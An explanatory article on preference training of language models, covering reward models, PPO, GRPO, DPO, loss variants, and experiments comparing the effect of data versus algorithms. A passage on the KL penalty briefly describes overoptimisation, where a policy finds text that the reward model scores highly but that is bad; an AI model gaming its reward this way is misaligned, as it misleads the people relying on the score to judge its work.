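# Are data, reward signals and evaluation the bottleneck in RLHF, rather than the training algorithm?

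## How is a language model trained on preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It comes after pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) over trillions of tokens of text. A network that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, which is different from answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a pre-trained Llama model from Meta names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3, a Llama model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

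In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play, and researchers began to apply the idea to language models in 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the three-stage recipe behind InstructGPT, and OpenAI then used much the same methods to train ChatGPT. Preference training is only one of the many more stages in 2026 recipes, but its basic parts have hardly changed.

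Researchers have proposed many algorithms for the last stage, but they disagree about how much the choice of algorithm matters compared with the judgements used in training and the tests run afterwards.

### Two responses and a label

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a person writes a good answer to a prompt. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about an overdue assignment. The written answer tells the student to acknowledge the delay, explain it and promise a new date, and includes a short draft to copy. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 13,000 prompts, some from users of OpenAI's models and some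 from the 40 contractors they had hired to label data.

The resulting model answers questions. It is also the first version of the policy, the probability distribution over responses that all later training adjusts. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$.

Good example answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the developer samples two responses to the student's question from the fine-tuned model. One offers a courteous draft. The other advises the student to plead a busy week and adds that professors have to deal with it. A labeller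 picks the courteous draft, and the prompt, the two responses and that choice form one preference pair.

Real pairs are rarely this clean. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. Google's Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", while OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence and added that this could change. The person preferred GPT-4's reply. The label records only this choice, not the reason for it, so the correct name, the longer answer and the cautious tone all get the same credit.

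Labellers can also rank more than two responses at once. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

A language model can label the preferences in place of a person, which researchers call AI feedback. The rest of the training process stays the same. The model, known as an LLM judge, receives a prompt containing the user's question, both responses and instructions for comparing them. In a widely copied version of those instructions, the judge must weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, avoid favouring a response for its length or position, and return a verdict of A, B or a tie. Much of the appeal is the lower cost, since open research groups could not afford data budgets that Lambert puts at 100,000 to 1 million dollars. Most of the popular public datasets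 for preference training now use labels from a strong model, a practice that began with UltraFeedback.

### From labels to a score

Training needs a number for each response, and a label gives only an order. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

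$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the courteous draft has a reward of 2 and the brusque reply a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so labellers should prefer the courteous draft 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

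The formula predicts some disagreement even if every labeller records a choice faithfully. With a reward gap of 1, the worse response wins 27% of comparisons. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a chooser who perceives each reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The formula also depends only on the gap between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to the student's question changes no predicted preference, so a score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

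The reward model is a network that estimates these hidden rewards. Its builders usually take the fine-tuned language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the observed labels probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and an average over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the loss is

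$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The pair adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss if the model scores the courteous draft 1 point above the brusque reply, and 1.31 if it scores the draft 1 point below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. The labels are the only information about quality in this loss, so a wrong label affects the scores in the same way as a correct one.

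### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer can change the policy so that its responses score higher. Doing only that would be risky. The reward model has learned from a limited set of responses, and a policy that moves far from them can find text that scores well and is bad, which is the problem of overoptimisation. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from the opening stage:

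$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. If the courteous draft scores 2.0 and its log-probability has risen by 5 since training began, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5. The penalty also helps keep the policy from producing only a few high-scoring responses.

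A response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so the reward can't be differentiated back through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning gets around this by sampling responses, scoring them, and making the tokens in high-scoring responses more probable and those in low-scoring responses less probable. InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this. One round of PPO works as follows.

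1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A further network, the value model, predicts from each partial response how much reward is still to come. The difference between what came and the prediction is the advantage $A_t$ of token $t$: positive if things turned out better than expected.
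4. The algorithm takes a few gradient steps on this batch, and the round begins again with fresh responses.

The name "proximal" refers to a limit on the gradient steps. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. For each token PPO maximises

$$\begin{cases} A_t \times \text{the smaller of } \rho_t \text{ and } 1+\varepsilon, & \text{if } A_t \text{ is positive} \\ A_t \times \text{the larger of } \rho_t \text{ and } 1-\varepsilon, & \text{if } A_t \text{ is negative} \end{cases}$$

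Researchers call this limit clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it has become 20% more probable. If its probability has dropped by 30% instead, the push remains, since the update still has ground to make up. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) gives the reason for the clipping: without some such constraint, maximising the objective would produce excessively large updates. The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse. The clip keeps the policy near its version of a few steps ago, while the penalty keeps it near the model from which the whole run started.

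This training requires a lot of memory and computation. The policy, reference policy, reward model and value model must sit in memory together, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, and the policy has to keep generating new text throughout.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt. To get each response's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 therefore get advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The rewards can come from a reward model or, as is common in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

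### The same objective without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, starts from the KL-penalised objective above and ends with no reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got there by noticing that the objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

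The formula multiplies the probability of each response under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too many to compute, so the formula had been of little direct use.

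But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = g_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad g_{\pi^*}(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains can go straight into the reward model's loss, with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$:

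$$\text{loss for one pair} = -\log \sigma\big(g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)$$

As before, training minimises the average loss over all pairs. The loss is the same except that the reward is now the implicit reward $g_{\pi_\theta}$, which is $\beta$ times the increase in a response's log-probability since training began. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted preference for the courteous draft is 50%. Each gradient step pushes the probability of the courteous draft up and that of the brusque reply down, and the push is stronger for pairs that the implicit reward still puts in the wrong order.

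DPO and RLHF have the same exact optimum if Bradley–Terry describes the labels, but training on a finite set of pairs may not reach it. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair, so it can fall while both become less probable, provided that the rejected one falls further. Lambert describes this as a known behaviour of DPO whose practical effect is still unclear. The lost probability moves to other text, possibly text that no labeller saw.

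### Who wrote the responses

PPO and DPO differ in their formulas and usually also in where their training text comes from. Wang and colleagues treat the source of the text as a separate design choice. PPO learns from on-policy data, which are responses the policy itself has just written. Standard DPO learns from offline data, a fixed set of response pairs collected beforehand.

Ideally those pairs come from the reference policy. In practice developers like to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from other models. A team that trains on the South African pair, for example, trains on responses from Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4, regardless of what its own model would have written. As a partial remedy, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO begins. The worry is coverage, meaning how well the data include the responses that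 the trained policy will produce.

DPO can also run online. The current policy generates new responses, a judge or reward model labels them, and the policy is trained on them with the DPO loss. PPO, in turn, has an offline component, because its reward model is trained on pairs that already exist. For InstructGPT, most of those pairs came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO. Late in a run, the reward model is therefore scoring new kinds of text on the basis of older judgements. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the current best policy, training a new reward model on them and then training a new policy.

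### Evaluation, and where each part enters

After training, the new policy and a rival model both answer the student's question or, better, a question that wasn't used in training. A person or an LLM judge picks the better response. The new policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response is picked. In 2022, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pre-trained model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons, on prompts from customers whose data wasn't in the training set. Developers also run tests with fixed answers. A win rate, however, comes from readers choosing between two texts, as the training labels do, so anything that sways the choice in training can also sway it in evaluation.

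| | PPO or GRPO with a reward model | DPO on offline pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Demonstrations, the pairs behind the reward model, prompts, and fresh responses from the policy | Demonstrations and a fixed set of pairs |
| Reward signal | A score from the reward model for every fresh response | The labels themselves, through the implicit reward |
| Algorithm | How to estimate advantages, limit updates and apply the KL penalty | The pairwise loss and the value of $\beta$ |
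| Evaluation | Choosing settings during development and comparing finished models | The same |

The rows in the table are not fully independent. A team that replaces PPO with offline DPO changes the algorithm, but it also stops collecting fresh responses and stops using a separate reward model to score them. If the new model is worse, any of these three changes may be the cause.

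## What does the bottleneck claim say, and what would test it?

Song (2026) makes the bottleneck claim most directly, in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. Song sorts 41 methods by how they make their training data and draws six design principles. Under one of these, "Evaluation Fidelity Sets the Upper Bound", Song writes that improving the judge "often yields larger gains than modifying downstream objectives". The objectives are losses such as those of PPO and DPO.

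Song cites nothing for this principle and describes no experiment that compares a better judge with a better loss. The nearest support is a remark that human labellers often disagree too much on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what a model can learn from their labels. Song supports this remark with a study of language models as judges of translation and a survey of LLM judges. Disagreement among labellers is a good reason to think that some limit exists, but we can't infer from it how close current systems are to that limit, or how much a new loss would gain by comparison. The principle still deserves some weight as a specialist's summary of a large literature.

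Lambert's textbook takes a similar view. Its chapter on reinforcement learning calls the algorithms the most complex part of RLHF but adds that "the largest determining factor in its success is the data". In the chapter on DPO and its relatives, Lambert ranks the choice among these algorithms well below the initial model and the data in importance. That ranking covers only a family of closely related losses. In the wider comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning, Lambert reports that DPO comes out "a hair behind".

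The initial model ranks so high because, as Lambert argues in the book's opening chapter, pre-training determines most of what a finished model could do, and later training draws it out. The chapter's example is OLMoE Instruct, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 in a second version with new post-training and largely the same pre-training. Post-training evidently matters a great deal, but a new recipe can change data, rewards and algorithms together, so we can't tell from these scores which of them caused the gain.

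Versions of the idea are older. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) pointed out that RLHF takes optimisation methods from control theory, where success is clearly defined, and applies them to human values, where it isn't. It identified the reward model as the poorly understood part. A blog post, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), makes a similar case about AI in general. It argues that forecasters credit algorithms with any progress that extra computing power doesn't explain, when much of that progress comes from better data. The post bases this on its author's experience and admits that it has no detailed evidence.

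Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) listed problems with RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They called a problem tractable if better RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

| Where the problem arises | Problems listed | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 10 | 4 |
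| Reward model | 5 | 4 |
| Policy | 6 | 2 |
| Training reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

The reward model has by far the highest share of fundamental problems, which fits the bottleneck claim. But this count doesn't show how large the problems are, and Casper and colleagues describe the line between their two labels as soft. One of the fundamental policy problems also counts against the claim. A policy can fail in deployment even if every reward in training was correct, because it may have learned a goal that just happened to match the right one in the training examples.

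### Three readings

People who call data, reward signals and evaluation the bottleneck in RLHF are making at least three different claims, and each needs its own evidence. Let $Q(D, a)$ be the gold reward of the policy trained on data and reward signals $D$ with algorithm $a$.

The larger-gains reading compares two improvements. Replacing $D$ with something better, $D'$, raises quality more than replacing $a$ with a better algorithm $a'$:

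$$Q(D', a) - Q(D, a) \;>\; Q(D, a') - Q(D, a)$$

A team could test this reading by training one starting model on several datasets with several algorithms, tuning every combination with equal care and keeping the costs comparable. The reading is supported if changing the dataset affects the results more than changing the algorithm in most combinations, and it fails if changing the algorithm affects them more. Song's "often" makes the claim hard to refute because a single counterexample wouldn't count against it.

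The meaning of "better data" also matters. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) varied model size, data and algorithm, and found that the gains from additional data soon level off. A developer who tries to improve the data by collecting more of the same may therefore see little benefit and conclude that data was never the bottleneck, while one who pays for more careful labels could conclude that it was.

Under the ceiling reading, the data and signals set a level $C(D)$ that no algorithm can exceed. This claim alone is nearly empty, because every dataset has some best achievable result. It becomes a claim about bottlenecks only if we add that today's algorithms already come close to $C(D)$ and that better data would raise $C(D)$.

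An example from Casper and colleagues shows how such a limit can arise. Labellers always value type A responses at 1. They value type B responses at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook their merit in the other 60% and value them at 0. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these labels will therefore favour A, and a stronger optimiser would only produce A more reliably.

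If the 10 were a 2, B would be worth 0.8 on average and A would then be the better choice, but the labels would be the same. No algorithm trained only on these comparisons can tell the two cases apart, however many comparisons there are. Asking labellers how strongly they prefer a response could distinguish the cases, but that would be a change to the data.

Song's own survey identifies a second limit, which is hard to reconcile with a heading about *the* upper bound. If both responses in a pair are almost equally good, or one is perfect and the other nonsense, the model learns little from the comparison, even with a flawless judge. A developer who improves the judge but keeps sampling such pairs may gain nothing.

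To test the reading that labels set a ceiling, researchers can hold the labels fixed and vary the algorithm and the amount of training. The results would support this reading if many different algorithms levelled off at about the same gold reward, and that level rose once the labels improved. If a new algorithm reaches a clearly higher gold reward with the same labels, the supposed ceiling was too low. The test requires knowing the gold reward, which is unknown in ordinary use.

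On the measurement reading, the obstacle is that researchers can't tell which algorithm is better, because the errors in their scores are at least as large as the differences between good algorithms. Each score is $Q$ plus error. Some of the error is chance, from randomness in training and the choice of test prompts, and some is bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

The obvious check is to repeat the comparison with a different random seed, set of prompts or judge. The measurement reading gains support if the ranking of the two algorithms flips. A stable ranking is only limited evidence against it, because a biased ranking can also be repeatable. As Casper and colleagues point out, training and evaluation usually both rely on human approval, so their failures are correlated. A convincing refutation would need an outside standard, such as tasks with known answers.

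None of the three readings implies another. Even if there is a ceiling, current algorithms could be far below it, and a better algorithm might then gain more than better data. Song asserts a ceiling in the principle's heading and larger gains in its explanation, as if one followed from the other. The measurement reading, if true, weakens some of the evidence for the larger-gains reading, because two algorithms can tie on an evaluation that can't separate them without being equally good.

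### Why "matters more" is hard to measure

Even with a perfect evaluation, the larger-gains reading may have no single answer. Suppose a team trains the same model on two datasets with two algorithms and gets these benchmark scores:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Gain from the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Dataset B | 58 | 64 | 6 |
| Gain from dataset B | 2 | 8 | |

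A researcher who has only dataset A will report that the algorithm makes no difference, while one who has only dataset B will report a gain of 6 points. Switching from A to B adds 2 points with the old algorithm and 8 with the new one. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is 6 points, the difference between the new algorithm's gains on the two datasets.

Switching both the dataset and the algorithm raises the score from 56 to 64, but how much of that 8-point gain is credited to each depends on the order of the switches. If the dataset is switched first, data gets 2 points and the algorithm gets 6. If the algorithm is switched first, data gets all 8. Averaging the two orders gives data 5 points and the algorithm 3, which seems to favor data, but no single switch produces a gain of 5 or 3 points.

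How much the algorithm matters can depend on the size of the model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares three algorithms on models of three sizes, trained to use tools rather than to match human preferences. At 1.5 billion parameters, algorithms designed for more exploration clearly beat standard GRPO. At 3 billion and 7 billion, their advantage shrank, and GRPO matched or beat them. The 7-billion model was trained on a different reward, so the two smaller models give the cleanest comparison. An experimenter with only the smallest model would have concluded that the algorithm matters a lot. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to choose the starting model together with the task and the type of feedback.

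The answer also depends on what else is in the comparison. Add a third dataset with scrambled labels that scores 40 under both algorithms, and the spread between datasets under the new algorithm triples, from 8 points to 24. Data now seems to matter three times as much, though nobody has learned anything new about datasets A and B. A badly tuned algorithm would tilt the result the other way. Any statement that data matters more than algorithms is therefore a statement about some range of datasets and some range of algorithms, and authors rarely say which ranges they have in mind.

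Cost also complicates the comparison between data and algorithms. A gain of 2 points from relabelling a few hundred pairs may be better value than a gain of 6 points from an algorithm that needs twice the computing power. A weaker algorithm could also lead to a better model if it lets a team test changes to the data more quickly. Lambert defends the use of DPO, despite its slightly worse results, partly because its simplicity makes such tests quick.

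### Is fresh sampling data or algorithm?

More basically, researchers don't agree on what counts as data and what counts as part of the algorithm. Fresh sampling is hard to classify because it changes along with the update rule when a team swaps PPO for offline DPO. Lambert's textbook treats it as a property of both. The chapter on reinforcement learning describes algorithms as on-policy or off-policy, while the chapter on DPO calls a dataset "on-policy" when some of its responses come from the model being trained.

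Song defines data most broadly. The survey's main table lists PPO, DPO and GRPO as combinations of data choices. PPO learns from fresh responses with individual scores, DPO from existing pairs and GRPO from fresh groups. Song's data pipeline even includes the choice of loss, in its last stage. With a pipeline defined this way, the claim that it governs the outcome is almost true by definition, so it can't be evidence that algorithms matter little.

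Whether a result supports the bottleneck claim can depend on whether the improvement is credited to the algorithm or to the data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) presents an RLHF algorithm that chooses which responses to compare as it goes, using an estimate of its reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 preference choices, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. This is a tenfold gain in data efficiency from a better algorithm, but it is also accurate to say that the algorithm helped mainly by collecting better data.

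Explanations of the differences between algorithms can also involve data. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Yuda Song, Swamy and colleagues attribute a difference between online reinforcement learning and offline methods such as DPO to online data and coverage. When a team repeats the cycle of labelling and training, the policy also generates the responses used as data in the next round. Casper and colleagues warn that features the reward model overrates then become more common, while those it underrates disappear. An algorithm that narrows the policy's range of responses in the first round therefore changes the dataset for the second.

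An experiment can avoid part of this problem by treating fresh sampling as a separate factor from the update rule and the source of the labels. A team could run PPO, save every response and score, and train a second model on that record with a different loss. Differences in the text or scores could not then explain a gap between the two models. The comparison would still favour PPO somewhat, because the saved responses were fresh for the PPO policy but would become less like the second model's own responses as it drifted away from that policy.

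## How much changes when only the algorithm or only the dataset changes?

The direct way to compare data with algorithms is to start from one model and change only one of them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to do this for both. It started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn. It tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8 across the categories.

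### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

Ivison and colleagues compared 14 datasets by training the model on each with DPO. UltraFeedback counts twice, once with an overall score for each response and once with the average of separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. The version with averaged scores did best, at 61.0. The worst result was 51.5, which is 5.3 points below the model with no preference training. It came from training on votes cast in 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare the answers of two models.

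They then trained with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (averaged scores) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five preference datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.7 points on average. The best and worst datasets were 6.3 points apart under either algorithm. They concluded that the quality of the preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts.

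The choice of dataset probably does matter more than the choice of algorithm in these experiments, but the size of the gap is easy to overstate. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness from good preference data, and up to 1.2% in general domains from PPO. However, the gain from data is measured against the model before any preference training, while the gain from PPO is measured against DPO on the same data. Comparing the full range of 14 datasets with the gap between two algorithms also exaggerates the difference, because the best and worst of 14 will usually be further apart than two picked at random. A fairer comparison for PPO's 0.7-point gain over DPO is the average gap between two datasets, which is 2.5 points across all pairs of the 14.

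| Datasets compared, all under DPO | Best minus worst | Average gap between two |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Without the two Chatbot Arena sets | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| UltraFeedback with overall and with averaged scores | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Removing the two datasets of Chatbot Arena votes halves the range of average scores. Their low averages come mostly from safety, where the starting model scored 91.8 and the models trained on these votes scored 67.3 and 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Without safety in the average, the 2023 votes rank fourth of the 14 datasets, so whether they are bad data depends on what the evaluation covers.

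How much a developer can gain by switching datasets depends on the one they already use. A team training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes could gain 9.5 points by switching to UltraFeedback, far more than PPO gained on any dataset. None of the 14 datasets was better than UltraFeedback with averaged scores, so a team already using it could gain only from PPO.

Dataset size complicates the comparison a little further. Three of the five datasets had been cut down, and on all three, DPO with the full dataset scored higher than PPO with the smaller one: 57.8 against 57.3 on StackExchange, 58.1 against 57.9 on HH-RLHF and 59.2 against 58.7 on Nectar. The full datasets are between 2.6 and 8 times as large. The tables give a single score for each combination, so margins this small could be chance, but they suggest that switching from DPO to PPO helped about as much as adding a few times more pairs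 of the same kind.

### Large changes behind a small average

PPO gained only 0.3 points overall on Nectar. But its coding score rose from 39.0 to 45.6 and its reasoning score from 45.8 to 51.2, while truthfulness fell from 68.1 to 60.1. The choice of algorithm would have mattered a lot to a team building a coding assistant from that dataset.

The same pattern appears, more weakly, in the averages over the five datasets. Compared with DPO, PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but nearly all of that came from Chatbot Arena, where training on the votes reduced safety less with PPO (to 79.4) than with DPO (to 67.3). Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain some of the improvement in reasoning.

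Factual knowledge hardly responded to anything. All 14 datasets left it between 54.7 and 55.7, and PPO changed it by 0.1 on average.

The other two factors, reward model size and the choice of training prompts, had narrow effects. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average by only 0.6 points. Using GSM8K's own training questions as prompts for PPO, again with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, took GSM8K accuracy to 62%, compared with 46% for the starting model. Adding a broader mix of maths and coding prompts slightly lowered the overall average with all four reward models tested.

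PPO and DPO differ in more than their loss, so researchers who want to study the loss on its own have to keep the preference pairs fixed and change only the loss.

### Twenty losses on the same pairs

Researchers have published dozens of variants of DPO, most of which change the loss but use the same kind of offline data. IPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one. SimPO drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, so that long and short responses are on the same scale. ORPO adds supervised fine-tuning to the preference loss, and KTO needs only single responses marked as good or bad. Researchers still report improvements from new variants. *ξ-DPO* (2026), for example, reports a 12% relative improvement in win rate over AlphaDPO, an earlier variant, on one Mistral model.

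*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 other losses in the same code, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with five random seeds per loss. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, and the score was accuracy on the test problems. DPO averaged 49.8%. None of the 19 alternatives was significantly better, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

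This result is weaker evidence of equal performance than it sounds. ORPO averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, which would usually count as significant on its own. But with 19 comparisons, chance would produce about one p-value below 0.05, so Li divided the threshold by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. Another variant, DPOP, gained 3.9 points and also missed the threshold.

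The correction is reasonable, but it leaves open whether these gains are real. Li states that five seeds were enough to detect gains of one point with 80% probability, but the test could easily miss a gain of that size. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, which puts the standard error of the gap between DPO and ORPO at about one point. Other evidence doesn't settle the matter either. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter Falcon model on maths reasoning and found DPO better than both ORPO and KTO.

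A software bug adds to the doubt. The code never passed the random seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so runs that were meant to differ saw the examples in the same order. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds. After finding the bug, Li reran five of the main methods at this model size with three working seeds each. Their ranking stayed the same, but DPO dropped from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO from 43.4% to 38.7%. Those shifts are larger than many of the differences between the 20 losses.

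SimPO's poor result may also come from its settings. Li used default values instead of tuning each method, and gave SimPO the same $\beta$ of 0.1 as DPO, with a target margin of 0.5. Because SimPO averages over tokens, its scores are much smaller than DPO's. Hardly any pair of sensible answers would reach a margin of 0.5 at that $\beta$, because the preferred response's average log-probability per token would have to be 5 higher than the rejected one's, which makes its tokens typically about 150 times as probable.

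### What remains after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned each of the eight losses they compared in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. To make ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, comparable to DPO, they gave each a separate fine-tuning stage and its own $\beta$.

On a task of summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning the new $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7. After tuning, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT reached 87.2%, compared with 35.6% for the model before preference training. Comparing a tuned DPO with an untuned ASFT could therefore have made a difference in tuning look like a large improvement in the algorithm.

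One difference did survive, on a harder task with larger models. Four of the losses, including DPO's, are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the gap between the scores of the two responses. The other four are pointwise: they push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. With scores $s_w$ and $s_l$, simple versions of the two are

$$\text{pairwise: } -\log\sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \text{pointwise: } -\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l)$$

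Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The pairwise loss is 0.31 and the pointwise loss is 1.44. If both scores drop by 1.5, the pairwise loss stays the same because the gap hasn't changed, but the pointwise loss falls to 0.95. Pointwise training therefore favors a shift that doesn't help separate good responses from bad ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that these shifts take up capacity that the model could have used for harder pairs.

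Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts scored by an LLM judge. Methods with a pairwise loss had win rates between 19.0% and 21.5%, and those with a pointwise loss between 13.5% and 17.3%, compared with 2.6% for the starting model. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise method with Mistral 7B, but the results were mixed with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers think the difference shows only at intermediate difficulty, because the model has more capacity than it needs on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones, whichever kind of loss is used.

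So the choice of loss can change scores by several points, but much of the literature on DPO variants is about smaller differences among pairwise losses. The ranking of those losses changed with the model and the benchmark. On Mistral 7B, for instance, SimPO came first on ArenaHard, while IPO came first on AlpacaEval 2, which also uses an LLM judge.

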